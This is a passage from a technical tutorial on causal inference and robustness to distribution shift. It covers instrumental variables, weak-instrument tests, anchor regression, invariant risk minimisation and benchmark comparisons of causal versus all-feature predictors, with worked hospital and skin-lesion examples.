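- *Independence*: it shares no hidden cause with the label. The rota ignores severity.
- *Exclusion*: it affects the label only through the feature. A doctor who prescribes high doses doesn't also order more of some other drug that raises the enzyme.

Together, independence and exclusion imply that the instrument is uncorrelated with the noise in the label's equation. If $\beta$ is the causal slope, then

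$$E[Z(Y - \beta X)] = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \beta = \frac{E[ZY]}{E[ZX]} = \frac{1}{1} = 1.$$

This model is also partially specified, because it doesn't specify the distribution of $H$. The instrumental estimate is less precise than the least squares estimate. With 400 patients, its standard error is 0.10, compared with 0.05 for least squares.

The usual way to compute the estimate is *two-stage least squares*:

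1. Regress the feature on the instruments and keep the fitted values $\hat X$. In the example, $\hat X = Z$.
2. Regress the label on $\hat X$. The slope is $E[ZY]/E[Z^2] = 1$.
3. Compute the standard error from the residuals $Y - \hat\beta X$, using the actual dose.

It is easy to skip step 3 by mistake. The standard error from the second regression would then be 1.5 times too large, because that regression's residuals are $3H$ instead of $2H$.

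Several instruments supply several equations. Suppose $Z = Z_1 + Z_2$, where $Z_1$ is the doctor's habit, $Z_2$ depends on which tablet sizes the pharmacy has in stock, and each has variance 0.5. Sampling error means that no single slope will satisfy both equations exactly. The *generalised method of moments* chooses the slope that comes closest:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_b\; g(b)^\top W g(b), \qquad g(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i Z_i(Y_i - bX_i).$$

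The matrix $W$ sets how much each equation counts. Two-stage least squares uses the inverse of the average of $Z_iZ_i^\top$, which is the best choice if the noise is equally variable at all values of the instruments. Otherwise, weighting the equations by the inverse of their estimated covariance matrix gives the most precise estimate in large samples.

### Limited-information maximum likelihood

A full model of the hospital would include an equation for how doctors choose doses. *Limited-information maximum likelihood* (LIML) specifies only the label's equation. For the dose it uses an unrestricted linear regression on the instruments, and it lets the noise in the two equations have any correlation, without modelling the hidden cause behind it. As Londschien (2025), in *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression*, shows, maximising this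 likelihood with normal noise amounts to minimising

$$\frac{\text{variation in } Y - bX \text{ that the instruments explain}}{\text{variation in } Y - bX \text{ that they do not explain}}.$$

Two-stage least squares minimises the numerator alone. With one instrument and one feature, both objectives reach zero at the same slope. The methods differ when there are many weak instruments, because even useless instruments explain some noise by chance.

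Suppose an analyst has 2,000 patients and ten instruments that account for a variance of only 0.01 in the dose, while $H$ still has variance 1. The numerator is then about

$$20(1-b)^2 + 10(3-b)^2.$$

The first term is the real signal ($2{,}000 \times 0.01$), and the second is noise that ten instruments explain by chance. The minimum is at $b = 1.67$, so the error of two-stage least squares is a third of that of least squares, whose slope would be about 2.98. Dividing by the denominator, which is about $1{,}990(3-b)^2$, turns the second term into a constant, so the ratio is smallest at $b = 1$.

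That is why analysts often prefer LIML when instruments are weak, but its estimates vary more from sample to sample. The cancellation also requires the noise to have the same variance at all values of the instruments. If the instruments are strong, LIML converges to the causal slope even when the noise isn't normal.

### Checking the strength of the instruments

The standard diagnostic is the *first-stage F-statistic*, which tests whether the instruments explain the feature. In the example with ten instruments, it would be about $1 + 20/10 = 3$. By the same approximation, two-stage least squares has about $1/F$ of the bias of least squares, which helps explain the common rule that $F$ should exceed 10. Londschien traces the rule to a result by Staiger and Stock for one instrument and one feature. In that setting, if the expected $F$ exceeds 10, the bias is at most 10% of that of least squares,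 but the result guarantees only 85% coverage for nominal 95% intervals.

The rule is also less reliable outside that simple case. *Weak Instrumental Variables* (2021) cites critical values that depend on the number of instruments, and *The First-stage F Test with Many Weak Instruments* (2023) proves that the test has the wrong error rate when there are many instruments relative to the sample size. When the noise varies in size or is correlated over time, *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recommends the *effective F-statistic*, which adjusts for both. *The Robust F-Statistic as a Test for Weak Instruments* (Windmeijer, 2023) examines designs where the ordinary robust F is large but the effective F is small. In these designs, two-stage least squares had much more bias than a version of the method of moments that takes its weights from the first-stage residuals.

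The *Anderson–Rubin test* doesn't need a threshold. For each candidate slope $b$, the analyst tests whether the instruments predict $Y - bX$. If $b$ is the causal slope, they shouldn't predict it, however weak they are. The confidence set contains every slope that the test doesn't reject. In a typical sample of 400 patients from the original example, the set would run from about 0.78 to 1.18. If the variance of $Z$ were only 0.005, the set would usually extend to infinity, correctly showing that the data can't limit the slope.

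### The condition that no test can confirm

With more instruments than features, an analyst can check whether the instruments give the same estimate. Suppose the pharmacy's stock also affects the enzyme directly, because the larger tablets have a different coating, so that $Y = X + 2H + 0.5Z_2$. The doctor's habit alone still gives a slope of 1, but the stock alone gives 1.5. Two-stage least squares with both instruments returns 1.25, and the *J-statistic* measures how far the moment equations remain from zero at that slope. The analyst compares it with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of instruments minus the number of features. At the 5% level, this over-identification test would detect the difference about 80% of the time with 400 patients, but only about 30% of the time with 100.

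A rejection doesn't show which instrument is invalid. Both might be valid, with the drug having different effects on the patients each one influences. Passing the test doesn't prove that exclusion holds either. If the doctor's habit also had a direct effect of 0.5, both instruments would give an estimate of 1.5 and the test wouldn't reject.

Lee (2026), in *Profiled Anderson–Rubin Test*, points out that the data identify only the sum $\pi\beta + \gamma$, where $\pi$ is the instrument's effect on the feature, $\beta$ is the feature's causal effect on the label, and $\gamma$ is the instrument's direct effect on the label. With one instrument, any $\beta$ fits the data if $\gamma$ is unrestricted, so no data can contradict the exclusion assumption that $\gamma = 0$. The analyst can instead assume that the direct effect is at most $g$ in either direction, which places $\beta$ within $g/|\pi|$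 of the usual estimate. In the original example, $g = 0.3$ gives a range of 0.7 to 1.3. If the habit moved the dose by only 0.2 per unit, the range would be −0.5 to 2.5.

These ranges ignore sampling error. To account for it, Lee keeps a candidate slope whenever the Anderson–Rubin test accepts it for at least one permitted direct effect. If the noise is normal with constant variance, this procedure controls false rejections no matter how weak the instruments are. In data on retirement saving, where the instrument was strong, the results nearly matched those of the conventional method. In data that used quarter of birth as an instrument for schooling, the weaker specification produced much wider sets.

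### Anchor regression: protection against shifts of limited size

The causal slope has a stable risk, but at the source hospital that risk is twice as high as it needs to be. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a compromise. An *anchor* $A$ is an observed variable that none of the other variables affects, such as the doctor's habit or the hospital. Let $P_A$ stand for the part of a variable that a linear regression on the anchor predicts. Anchor regression minimises

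$$E\left[\left((Y-bX) - P_A(Y-bX)\right)^2\right] + \gamma\,E\left[\left(P_A(Y-bX)\right)^2\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is now a penalty. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary least squares, and as $\gamma$ grows the solution approaches two-stage least squares. In the example the anchor predicts the term $(1-b)Z$, so the objective is

$$(3-b)^2 + \gamma(1-b)^2, \quad\text{with the minimum at}\quad b = \frac{3+\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

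To apply a penalty of $\gamma$, the analyst adds $\sqrt\gamma - 1$ times its predicted part to each of $X$ and $Y$, then runs ordinary least squares. With $\gamma = 9$, this means regressing $3Z + 3H$ on $3Z + H$, which gives a slope of $12/10 = 1.2$.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, the objective equals the worst-case risk over a set of shifts, where $\gamma$ limits the size of the shifts. In the example, the set contains every hospital where a term with mean square at most $\gamma$ replaces $Z$ in the dose equation. A penalty of $\gamma = 9$ covers the hospital where the variance of $Z$ is 9 and one where every doctor prescribes three units more than the source average.

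| Variance of $Z$ in the target | Risk of least squares (slope 2) | Risk of anchor regression (slope 1.2) | Risk of causal slope (1) | Lowest risk of any slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.28 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.36 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 10 | 3.60 | 4 | 3.60 |
| 19 | 20 | 4.00 | 4 | 3.80 |
| 49 | 50 | 5.20 | 4 | 3.92 |

The causal slope isn't the best slope in any row. Like the invariant predictors in the previous section, it is optimal only for the worst case over shifts of unlimited size.

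It also protects only against changes in how doses are set. If the new hospital's patients vary more in severity, so that $H$ has variance 9 and $Z$ still has variance 1, the risk is 36 for the causal slope, 29.2 for anchor regression and 10 for least squares. If $H$ and $Z$ are normally distributed, we can't distinguish this hospital from the one with more varied doctors using unlabelled doses alone, because the variance of $X$ is 10 at both. If the new hospital records which doctor prescribed each dose, it can measure the variation in habits and choose $\gamma$ accordingly.

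An anchor doesn't have to be a valid instrument. Suppose the anchor is the season, and winter makes patients sicker. As the penalty grows, the slope approaches 3. At that slope, the error is $-2Z$, which doesn't depend on severity. The slope therefore predicts well when severity shifts, though it has no causal meaning. The guarantee covers only larger versions of the changes that the anchor caused in the source data.

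Rothenhäusler and colleagues also suggest comparing the coefficients from least squares and anchor regression. Matching coefficients are evidence against a hidden common cause, but they can also arise by coincidence. For example, if the doctor's habit had a direct effect of 2 on the enzyme, $Y$ would equal $3X$ exactly and every penalty would give a slope of 3, although the causal slope would still be 1. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) adds a nonlinear version of anchor regression for curved relationships.

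### Causal regularisation: two environments instead of an instrument

Sometimes nobody has recorded the doctors' habits, but labelled data are available from two hospitals where the habits vary by different amounts. The method of Berarducci and colleagues, which extends earlier work on *causal regularisation*, can use the difference between the hospitals. With variances of 1 and 9 for $Z$, the average of $XY$ is 4 at one hospital and 12 at the other, and the average of $X^2$ is 2 and 10. Dividing the differences gives

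$$\frac{12 - 4}{10 - 2} = 1.$$

The subtraction works because the hidden cause adds the same amount, $E[X \cdot 2H] = 2$, to the average of $XY$ at both hospitals.

The penalty described in the previous section pulls the coefficients towards this solution. In the example, a penalty of $\gamma$ (on a different scale from the anchor penalty) protects against any variance of $Z$ up to $5 + 4\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0$ the slope is the pooled least-squares value of 1.33, and with $\gamma = 1$ it is 1.2. If the hospital were used as an anchor, the slope would stay at 1.33 for any penalty, because a hospital label captures only differences in averages, and here only the variances differ.

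Earlier causal regularisation required a linear system and one environment without interventions. Berarducci and colleagues' prediction guarantee requires only finite variances, and it allows interventions on the label. Reading the limit of the solutions as causal takes more:

- The average label, given its causal parents, is the same linear function in every environment.
- The average product of each feature with the causal residual is the same in every environment.
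- The environments differ enough, in every direction of the feature space, for the equations to have one solution.

The first condition fails in the drug example, since the best slope on $X$ is 2 at one hospital and 1.2 at the other. The method still finds the causal slope because the subtraction requires only the other two conditions. An analyst who suspects a hidden common cause should therefore concentrate on the second condition, which would fail if severity varied more at one hospital than at the other.

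The experimental results are mixed. Berarducci and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene from nine others in human retinal cells. They trained on unaltered cells and on cells with interventions on four of the nine genes, then tested on 417 other interventions. With all 12,605 training cells, ordinary least squares had lower error than the new method on 75.3% of the test interventions. With only 100 cells per environment, ordinary least squares had lower error on 22.8%. Most differences were small in both cases, but with few cells the new method avoided some of the largest errors.

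Cross-validation selected the penalty that minimized the difference between environments on held-out data. This criterion measures stability but not accuracy, so an analyst can't use it to decide how large a shift to prepare for. In two simulations, it selected the largest candidate penalty.

In *Causal Regularization*, Janzing (2019) uses the same name for a different technique, which applies ordinary ridge and lasso penalties to reduce the influence of hidden causes. The technique needs neither an instrument nor a second environment, but it relies on an idealised model in which the hidden causes affect the features and the label through randomly drawn coefficients.

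## Learning invariant representations with neural networks

The searches for invariant sets choose among features already measured, such as smoking or drug dose. In a photograph of a lesion, the lesion's border and the camera's colour cast affect the same pixels, so a network has to learn a *representation* (a list of numbers computed from the photograph) while it learns to predict from those numbers.

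*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem with two hidden variables. The core factors, such as the lesion's shape, determine the label. The non-core factors, such as the camera or a ruler next to the lesion, affect the photograph but not the label. The two are correlated, and the correlation changes from place to place. One skin-lesion classifier learned to associate rulers with cancer because photographs of malignant lesions were more likely to include one.

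Suppose only that correlation and the frequencies of the factors change. A model then predicts as well as possible on the target if its output ignores the non-core factors, its source loss is as low as possible, and the core factors found in the target also occur in the source. Analysts don't observe the core factors, so they can't directly check that a network ignores everything else.

### Invariant risk minimisation

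*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) proposed using differences between environments to find an invariant representation. If a network's representation contains only stable information, the best classifier built on it should be the same at every hospital. If the representation includes the colour cast, the best classifier should give the cast more weight at hospitals where it is a better clue.

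Let $\Phi$ be the representation, $w$ the classifier that uses it, and $R_e$ the risk in environment $e$. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) solves

$$\min_{\Phi, w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

For squared error and log loss, the constraint means that patients with the same representation have the same average label in every environment. This is weaker than what invariant causal prediction requires, because the noise in the label may vary between environments.

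The problem has two levels, since checking any representation means finding the best classifier for each environment. That is too slow for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty. They treat the network's whole output $f(x)$ as the representation and fix the classifier as multiplication by $w = 1$. The practical version, IRMv1, minimises

$$\sum_e\left[R_e(f) + \lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

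Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw two random batches of labelled examples from each environment.
2. Compute the average loss in each environment.
3. For each batch, calculate how fast the loss would change if every output were multiplied by a number slightly above 1.
4. Multiply the two rates from the same environment, which gives an unbiased estimate of the squared rate.
5. Add $\lambda$ times that product to the loss, and update the network.

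With squared error, the derivative is $2E[f(X)(f(X)-Y)]$. It is zero when no rescaling of the predictions would reduce the risk in that environment. The penalty therefore measures whether the outputs have the right scale at each hospital. It doesn't measure whether patients with the same score have the same disease rate across hospitals, which is what the original constraint requires. A network that always outputs zero also has a penalty of zero, so only the ordinary loss term penalizes it.

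### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on *Colored MNIST*, a version of the handwritten digits with a misleading clue. They built it in three steps:

1. Label each image 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip 25% of the labels at random, so that nobody can predict more than 75% of them from the digit.
3. Colour each image red or green. The colour matches the final label for 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

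Colour alone gives 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on pooled data | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from the digit alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM performed nearly as well as the network trained without colour, even though colour was not specified as the problem. But its comparison with ordinary training was uneven. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that the IRM network was chosen from many with random settings for having the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, while the settings for ordinary training were arbitrary. When Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods across ranges of random settings, using squared error, IRMv1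 still had much lower test loss than ordinary training. When they chose the IRMv1 network by its training objective, however, its test loss was notably higher than that of a network that always outputs zero.

### How many environments are enough

The constraint can also be too weak when there are few environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which some hidden features have a fixed relationship to the label and $d_e$ others have a relationship that varies between environments. Each feature is normally distributed within each class. If the photograph is a linear function of these features and the representation is also linear, IRM is guaranteed to discard the unstable features only when there are more than $d_e$ environments.

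For example, suppose half of the lesions are melanomas, and two features depend on the camera. Among melanomas, the features average 2 and 1 at the first hospital, and 1 and 2 at the second. Benign lesions have the negatives of these averages, and each feature has variance 1. The best weight on either feature alone differs between the hospitals, so neither satisfies IRM's constraint. But their sum averages 3 among melanomas and −3 among benign lesions at both hospitals, so the sum has the same best classifier at both and satisfies the constraint.

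A classifier that uses only the sum has an error rate of 1.7% at both hospitals. One that uses a stable border feature with averages of 1 and −1 and variance 1 would have an error rate of 15.9%, so the objective favours the camera-based classifier. At a third hospital where the melanoma averages are −1 and −2, the camera-based classifier would be wrong 98.3% of the time.

Each hospital adds one equation that the weights on the unstable features must satisfy. A solution usually exists when there are at least as many unstable features as hospitals. A third hospital with averages of 2 and 2 would rule out the sum, but photographs may contain hundreds of unstable features, and few analysts have data from that many hospitals.

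The problem also affects the earlier regression example with one cause, $X_1$, and one effect, $X_2$. In environments A and B, the predictor $0.92X_1 + 0.19X_2$ has a penalty of zero. Its risks are 0.71 and 0.86, both lower than the causal predictor's risk of 1, so IRMv1 would choose it however large $\lambda$ was. If the effect's sign flips in the target ($g = -1$, $s^2 = 1$), the predictor's risk is 1.52, which is worse than the causal predictor's but much better than the 2.73 of causal regularisation with a large penalty. A third environment with $g = 0$ and $s^2 = 1$ would rule out this predictor.

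Adding training environments may not help nonlinear networks at all. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features on inputs resembling the training environments and every feature on other inputs. Almost all training inputs fall in the first group, so the predictor looks invariant and its penalty is tiny. With 200 unstable features and one choice of settings, it differs from the invariant predictor on fewer than one in 70 billion training inputs. In an environment far enough from all the training ones, it behaves like an ordinary network on nearly every input. If the unstable correlations are also strongly reversed there, its error rate can exceed 97%.

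This proves that a bad solution exists, though training may not find it. A near-zero penalty on the source data therefore guarantees nothing about performance at a very different hospital. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several related methods, including one that penalises differences in risk between environments.

### A zero penalty without invariance

Kamath and colleagues found that replacing the original constraint with the derivative penalty can cause a failure that remains even with unlimited data and any number of environments of the same kind. Their example has two yes-or-no features, which we can take to be a lesion's border and the photograph's colour cast. Half of the lesions are melanomas. The border matches the diagnosis for 90% of patients at every hospital. The colour cast matches it for 80% at one source hospital, 75% at the other and 10% at the target.

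We code melanoma as 1 and benign as −1. Suppose a predictor outputs 0.9557 when both features suggest melanoma, 0.2943 when only the border does, −0.2943 when only the colour cast does, and −0.9557 when neither does. At the first hospital, $E[f^2]$ and $E[fY]$ are both 0.698. At the second, both are 0.665. The penalty is therefore zero at both hospitals, up to rounding, although the output depends heavily on the colour cast.

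The next table converts the outputs to probabilities and compares them with the true chance of melanoma.

| Lesions with an irregular border | Predicted | First hospital | Second hospital | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour cast also suggests melanoma | 98% | 97% | 96% | 50% |
| Colour cast suggests benign | 65% | 69% | 75% | 99% |

The prediction is slightly too high in the first row and too low in the second. These errors cancel in the derivative, so multiplying every output by the same number would not help at either hospital. This predictor would violate the original IRM constraint because the true rates differ between hospitals.

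| Predictor | Loss at first hospital | Loss at second hospital | Loss at target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the original constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The loss here is half the squared error. Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ makes the predictor rely more on the colour cast, which increases the target loss. All three predictors still make the same diagnoses as a predictor that uses only the border, and have an error rate of 10% at every hospital. But their probabilities become less accurate, which matters if doctors use them to decide whom to biopsy.

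In real networks trained on a version of Colored MNIST with these frequencies, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ordinary training. The two had about the same test loss, whereas the theory predicts that IRMv1 would do worse with a perfectly optimised network.

An exact constraint is also fragile when data are limited. Kamath and colleagues took three environments from which IRM learns the right predictor and changed the matching frequencies by at most half a percentage point, as sampling error might. With an unlimited penalty, IRM then produced only the predictor that always outputs zero. A moderate penalty can avoid this, but someone has to choose its size.

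### DomainBed and the choice of settings

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, made that decision part of the test. *Domain generalisation* means training on several environments and predicting in a new one from which no data are available. Their benchmark, DomainBed, compared IRM, ordinary training and seven other methods on seven image datasets. They held out each environment in turn, tried 20 random settings for every method, and repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. They chose among the settings in three ways:

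- *Training-environment validation* picks the settings with the best accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments.
- *Leave-one-environment-out validation* picks the settings that do best, on average, on a training environment left out of the fitting.
- *Oracle selection* uses labels from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report it for comparison but don't consider it a valid way to benchmark.

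Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that ordinary training, with a modern network and standard image augmentation, performed as well as the best available methods. On the PACS dataset, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, its average accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier published result. On Office-Home it was 67.5%, compared with 65.5%. Most earlier work on PACS had used a smaller network, so the larger one may explain some of the gain. Earlier claims of improvement call for similar caution, because a new method can appear better as a result of its network or tuning.

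Colored MNIST shows why the selection rule matters. Colour predicts 80% or 90% of labels in the training environments, and the digit predicts at most 75%. Both rules that avoid test labels would therefore select a network that uses colour, even when one training environment is left out. Only someone who expects the correlation to reverse, or who has labels from the test environment, would choose a network that uses the digit. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

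### Results from 2025 and 2026

Five years later, invariance methods still did not consistently beat ordinary training when the selection was fair. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, explain this by separating necessary from sufficient conditions for a model to be optimal in every environment. Two conditions are necessary:

- The model must be optimal in every training environment.
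- Its representation must keep all the information in the input about the stable causes of the label.

Optimality in training becomes sufficient if any one of three further conditions also holds: the representation responds only to the stable causes, the training environments cover every combination of stable and unstable factors, or the model is also optimal on every image altered without changing the stable causes. These results assume that each environment provides unlimited data and that every value of the stable causes appears somewhere in training.

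Nobody can verify a sufficient condition with data from only a few hospitals. Vuong and colleagues argue that methods that try to satisfy one can violate a necessary condition. For example, forcing the representation to have the same distribution at every hospital can erase diagnostic information if melanoma is more common at one of them. They propose a way to align representations that is meant to avoid this, and report that it beat the alternatives in all their experiments. They also argue that combining several networks helps preserve the necessary information, which may explain why such ensembles have outperformed ordinary training by a wide margin.

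Another possible explanation is that researchers have enforced the wrong kind of invariance. The right kind depends on the causal structure, as in Veitch and colleagues' analysis. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) propose SaCRL, which chooses among three invariance conditions during training: the representation is independent of the environment, it is independent of the environment given the label, or the label is independent of the environment given the representation. SaCRL measures how badly the current representation violates each condition and puts most of the penalty on the one it violates least. On data simulated from published causal networks, SaCRL identified the correct structure in 75% to 95% of runs.

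The table gives average accuracy (%) in environments left out of training. For the last three datasets, Behnam and Wang kept a pretrained image network fixed and trained only small layers on top.

| Method | Colored MNIST | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 56.5 |
| IRM | 21.3 | 62.2 | 74.5 | 56.1 |
| SaCRL | 45.2 | 64.3 | 78.7 | 59.6 |

SaCRL did best in every column, but its 45.2% accuracy on Colored MNIST is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Behnam and Wang attribute IRM's failure on Colored MNIST to its enforcing the wrong condition. That can't be the whole explanation, because the digit and the label have the same joint distribution in every environment, so a representation of the digit alone satisfies all three conditions. Difficulties in training and tuning probably matter too, since IRM reached 66.9% in the original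 experiment.

Behnam and Wang also chose the penalty strength by accuracy in the test environment, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz would call oracle selection. SaCRL's advantage disappeared when they trained the whole network and held out the photographs in PACS. It scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training and 95.2% for IRM. This was a single, fairly easy split, so larger gains might survive on sketches or paintings. But ordinary training of a larger network had already averaged 85.7% on PACS in DomainBed, far above any average in the table.

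### Checks before relying on a learned representation

The basic comparison for an invariant method is an all-feature predictor with the same network, image augmentation, number of trial settings and rule for choosing among them. If an analyst compares the best of 20 penalty strengths with one untuned ordinary network, the result is weak evidence about the penalty's effect. When the unstable feature is known, a network that never receives it is another useful baseline. On Colored MNIST, for example, a network given greyscale images outperformed IRM.

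A small penalty on the source data isn't enough, so the analyst should also test the original constraint by sorting held-out source patients into groups with similar network scores and comparing disease rates between hospitals within each group. In Kamath and colleagues' example, the rates of 69% and 75% would reveal the problem. The difference would be only about 1.1 standard errors with 1,000 patients per hospital, but about 3.4 with 10,000. This check would not detect reliance on the sum of two camera features, because patients with the same sum have the same disease rate at both hospitals, so detecting it would require data from another hospital.

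The definition of an environment also needs testing. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports tests of IRM on a coloured version of MNIST, divided in two ways. One division used four environments, each with a fixed colour for every label. The other used two environments with the same colours in different proportions, 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either division, though a network trained on grey images worked perfectly. A hospital could divide its data by clinic, by camera and by year, and leave out each group in turn. If the learned predictor beats ordinary training under only one of these divisions, the gain may not carry over to a new clinic.

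The analyst should state how they chose the penalty strength and whether they used target labels to do so. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it. If the analyst used target labels, they should also tune the all-feature predictor on those labels and report accuracy on other target patients.

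## Choosing between a causal predictor and one that uses every feature

A hospital that has found an invariant set of features, or trained a network to ignore the camera, still has to decide whether to use the resulting predictor. A causal predictor usually gives up some accuracy on patients like those in the training data in return for protection against changes in the features it ignores. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how large the shift is and which mechanism it affects. In the earlier regression example, the causal predictor did better only when an effect's strength, originally 1, fell below 0.38 or rose above 2.62. Anchor regression offers a compromise for shifts of limited size, but it requires someone to specify how large a shift to expect.

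### Sixteen tests on tabular data

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt compared the two kinds of predictor on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset came divided into groups, so they could train on some and test on another. In the diabetes task, for example, the groups were defined by race.

They classed the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner:

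- *Causal* features almost certainly affect the label, and the label is unlikely to affect them. For diabetes these included education, past smoking, sex and marital status.
- *Arguably causal* features include all of the causal ones, plus those whose influence is plausible but uncertain or may run both ways, such as obesity and diet.
- *Anti-causal* features are almost certainly effects of the label, such as high blood pressure in people with diabetes.

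For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt tuned boosted trees, neural networks and other standard methods by accuracy on held-out source data. On all 16 tasks, the predictors that used every feature were the most accurate on both the source groups and the new group, up to sampling error, followed by those that used the arguably causal features. On seven tasks, accuracy also fell significantly less for the all-feature predictors than for the causal ones. Even adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy on the new group in all five tasks that had such features.

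Methods designed to find causal predictors didn't help. On the eight tasks with enough training groups, invariant risk minimisation and four related methods never beat a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned features on only one of six tasks.

This is partly because the causal sets were very small, with 4 of 25 features for diabetes and 5 of 7,491 for hospital mortality. On seven tasks, the causal predictors did little more than give everyone the most common label. Those tasks show that a few features known to be causes can be too weak to be useful, but they provide little evidence about whether a strong causal predictor would transfer well. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test because they were much larger. On 15 tasks, predictors using those sets had a loss of accuracy indistinguishable from that of the all-feature predictors.

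Nastl and Hardt also checked whether a few misclassified features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time and tried 500 random subsets for each task. Subsets clearly beat the full set on only one task, predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. The random subsets that did so all left out the skill that the question tested. That skill is clearly a cause of the answer, so the exception doesn't favour causal predictors either.

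### Why the causal predictors may have lost

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the tasks where the causal predictors had lost by the most. Many of the features classed as causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, had the least stable relationships to the label. For many non-causal features, that relationship hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the features were misclassified or there were hidden common causes, so the tests didn't meet the conditions of the causal theory.

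This defends the theory but doesn't help an analyst much, because anyone who consulted the same research would probably have chosen similar features. Genuine causes can also have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California.

*When Shifts Happen* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2026) explains how a feature that is neither a cause nor an effect of the outcome can make a predictor more stable by carrying information about a hidden common cause whose distribution has changed. In the earlier example of smoking and a hidden gene, 26% of smokers were sick at the first hospital and 20% at the second, because fewer smokers at the second carried the gene. Suppose that a family history of the disease appears in the records of 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers. Among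 smokers with a family history, the disease rate is 29.5% at the first hospital and 28% at the second. Among those without one, it is 16.2% and 12%. These differences of 1.5 and 4.2 points are smaller than the original 6, although family history doesn't cause the disease.

Reddy and colleagues also measured accuracy with Nastl and Hardt's feature classes. The table gives the accuracy (%) on new groups.

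| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO (trains for the worst group) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |

The causal features did worst in every row, but the arguably causal features did slightly better than the full set in two rows. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against using only a small set of features that are certain to be causal than against leaving out a few doubtful ones.

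The shifts may also have been too small for causal predictors to show their value. Machlanski and colleagues simulated a larger one with

$$y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ contains the non-causal ones, and $s$ is 1 in training. Suppose $r$ is a single feature unrelated to $x$, with $b = 1$, and both $r$ and the noise have variance 1. The causal predictor then has a risk of $1 + s^2$ and the all-feature predictor a risk of $1 + (1-s)^2$. If $s$ stays at 1, the risks are 2 and 1. If the relationship reverses and $s$ becomes −1, they are 2 and 5. The causal predictor has lower risk once $s$ falls below one half. Nobody disputes that such a shift would favour it, so what matters is how often shifts like this happen.

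The causal guarantee concerns the worst case, so results on 16 tasks can't refute it. Nastl and Hardt accept the guarantee and question only how often real data meet its conditions. Their tests also can't rule out occasional large failures of the all-feature predictor. Even if the 16 tasks were a random sample of the shifts that analysts face, the causal predictor could still do better under up to 17% of shifts, at the 95% confidence level.

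### What a few target labels can settle

A hospital that has diagnoses for some of its patients can measure which predictor works better there, so it doesn't need to guard against every possible shift. Kostin and colleagues studied how many labeled patients this takes when an analyst has used plentiful source data to fit a linear predictor for each of several candidate feature sets.

Their skin-cancer graph has two causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two symptoms, $X_3$ and $X_4$:

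$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + N_Y, \qquad X_3 = Y + N_3, \qquad X_4 = Y + N_4.$$

The causes and the noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. In the target, the averages of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $N_3$ all rise by $t$, while the mechanism of $X_4$ stays the same. The table gives the target risk of each source-trained predictor.

| Features | $t = 0$ | $t = 1$ | $t = 2$ | $t = 3$ | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
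| $X_1$ | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 | $2 + t^2$ |
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and $X_4$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | $1/2$ |
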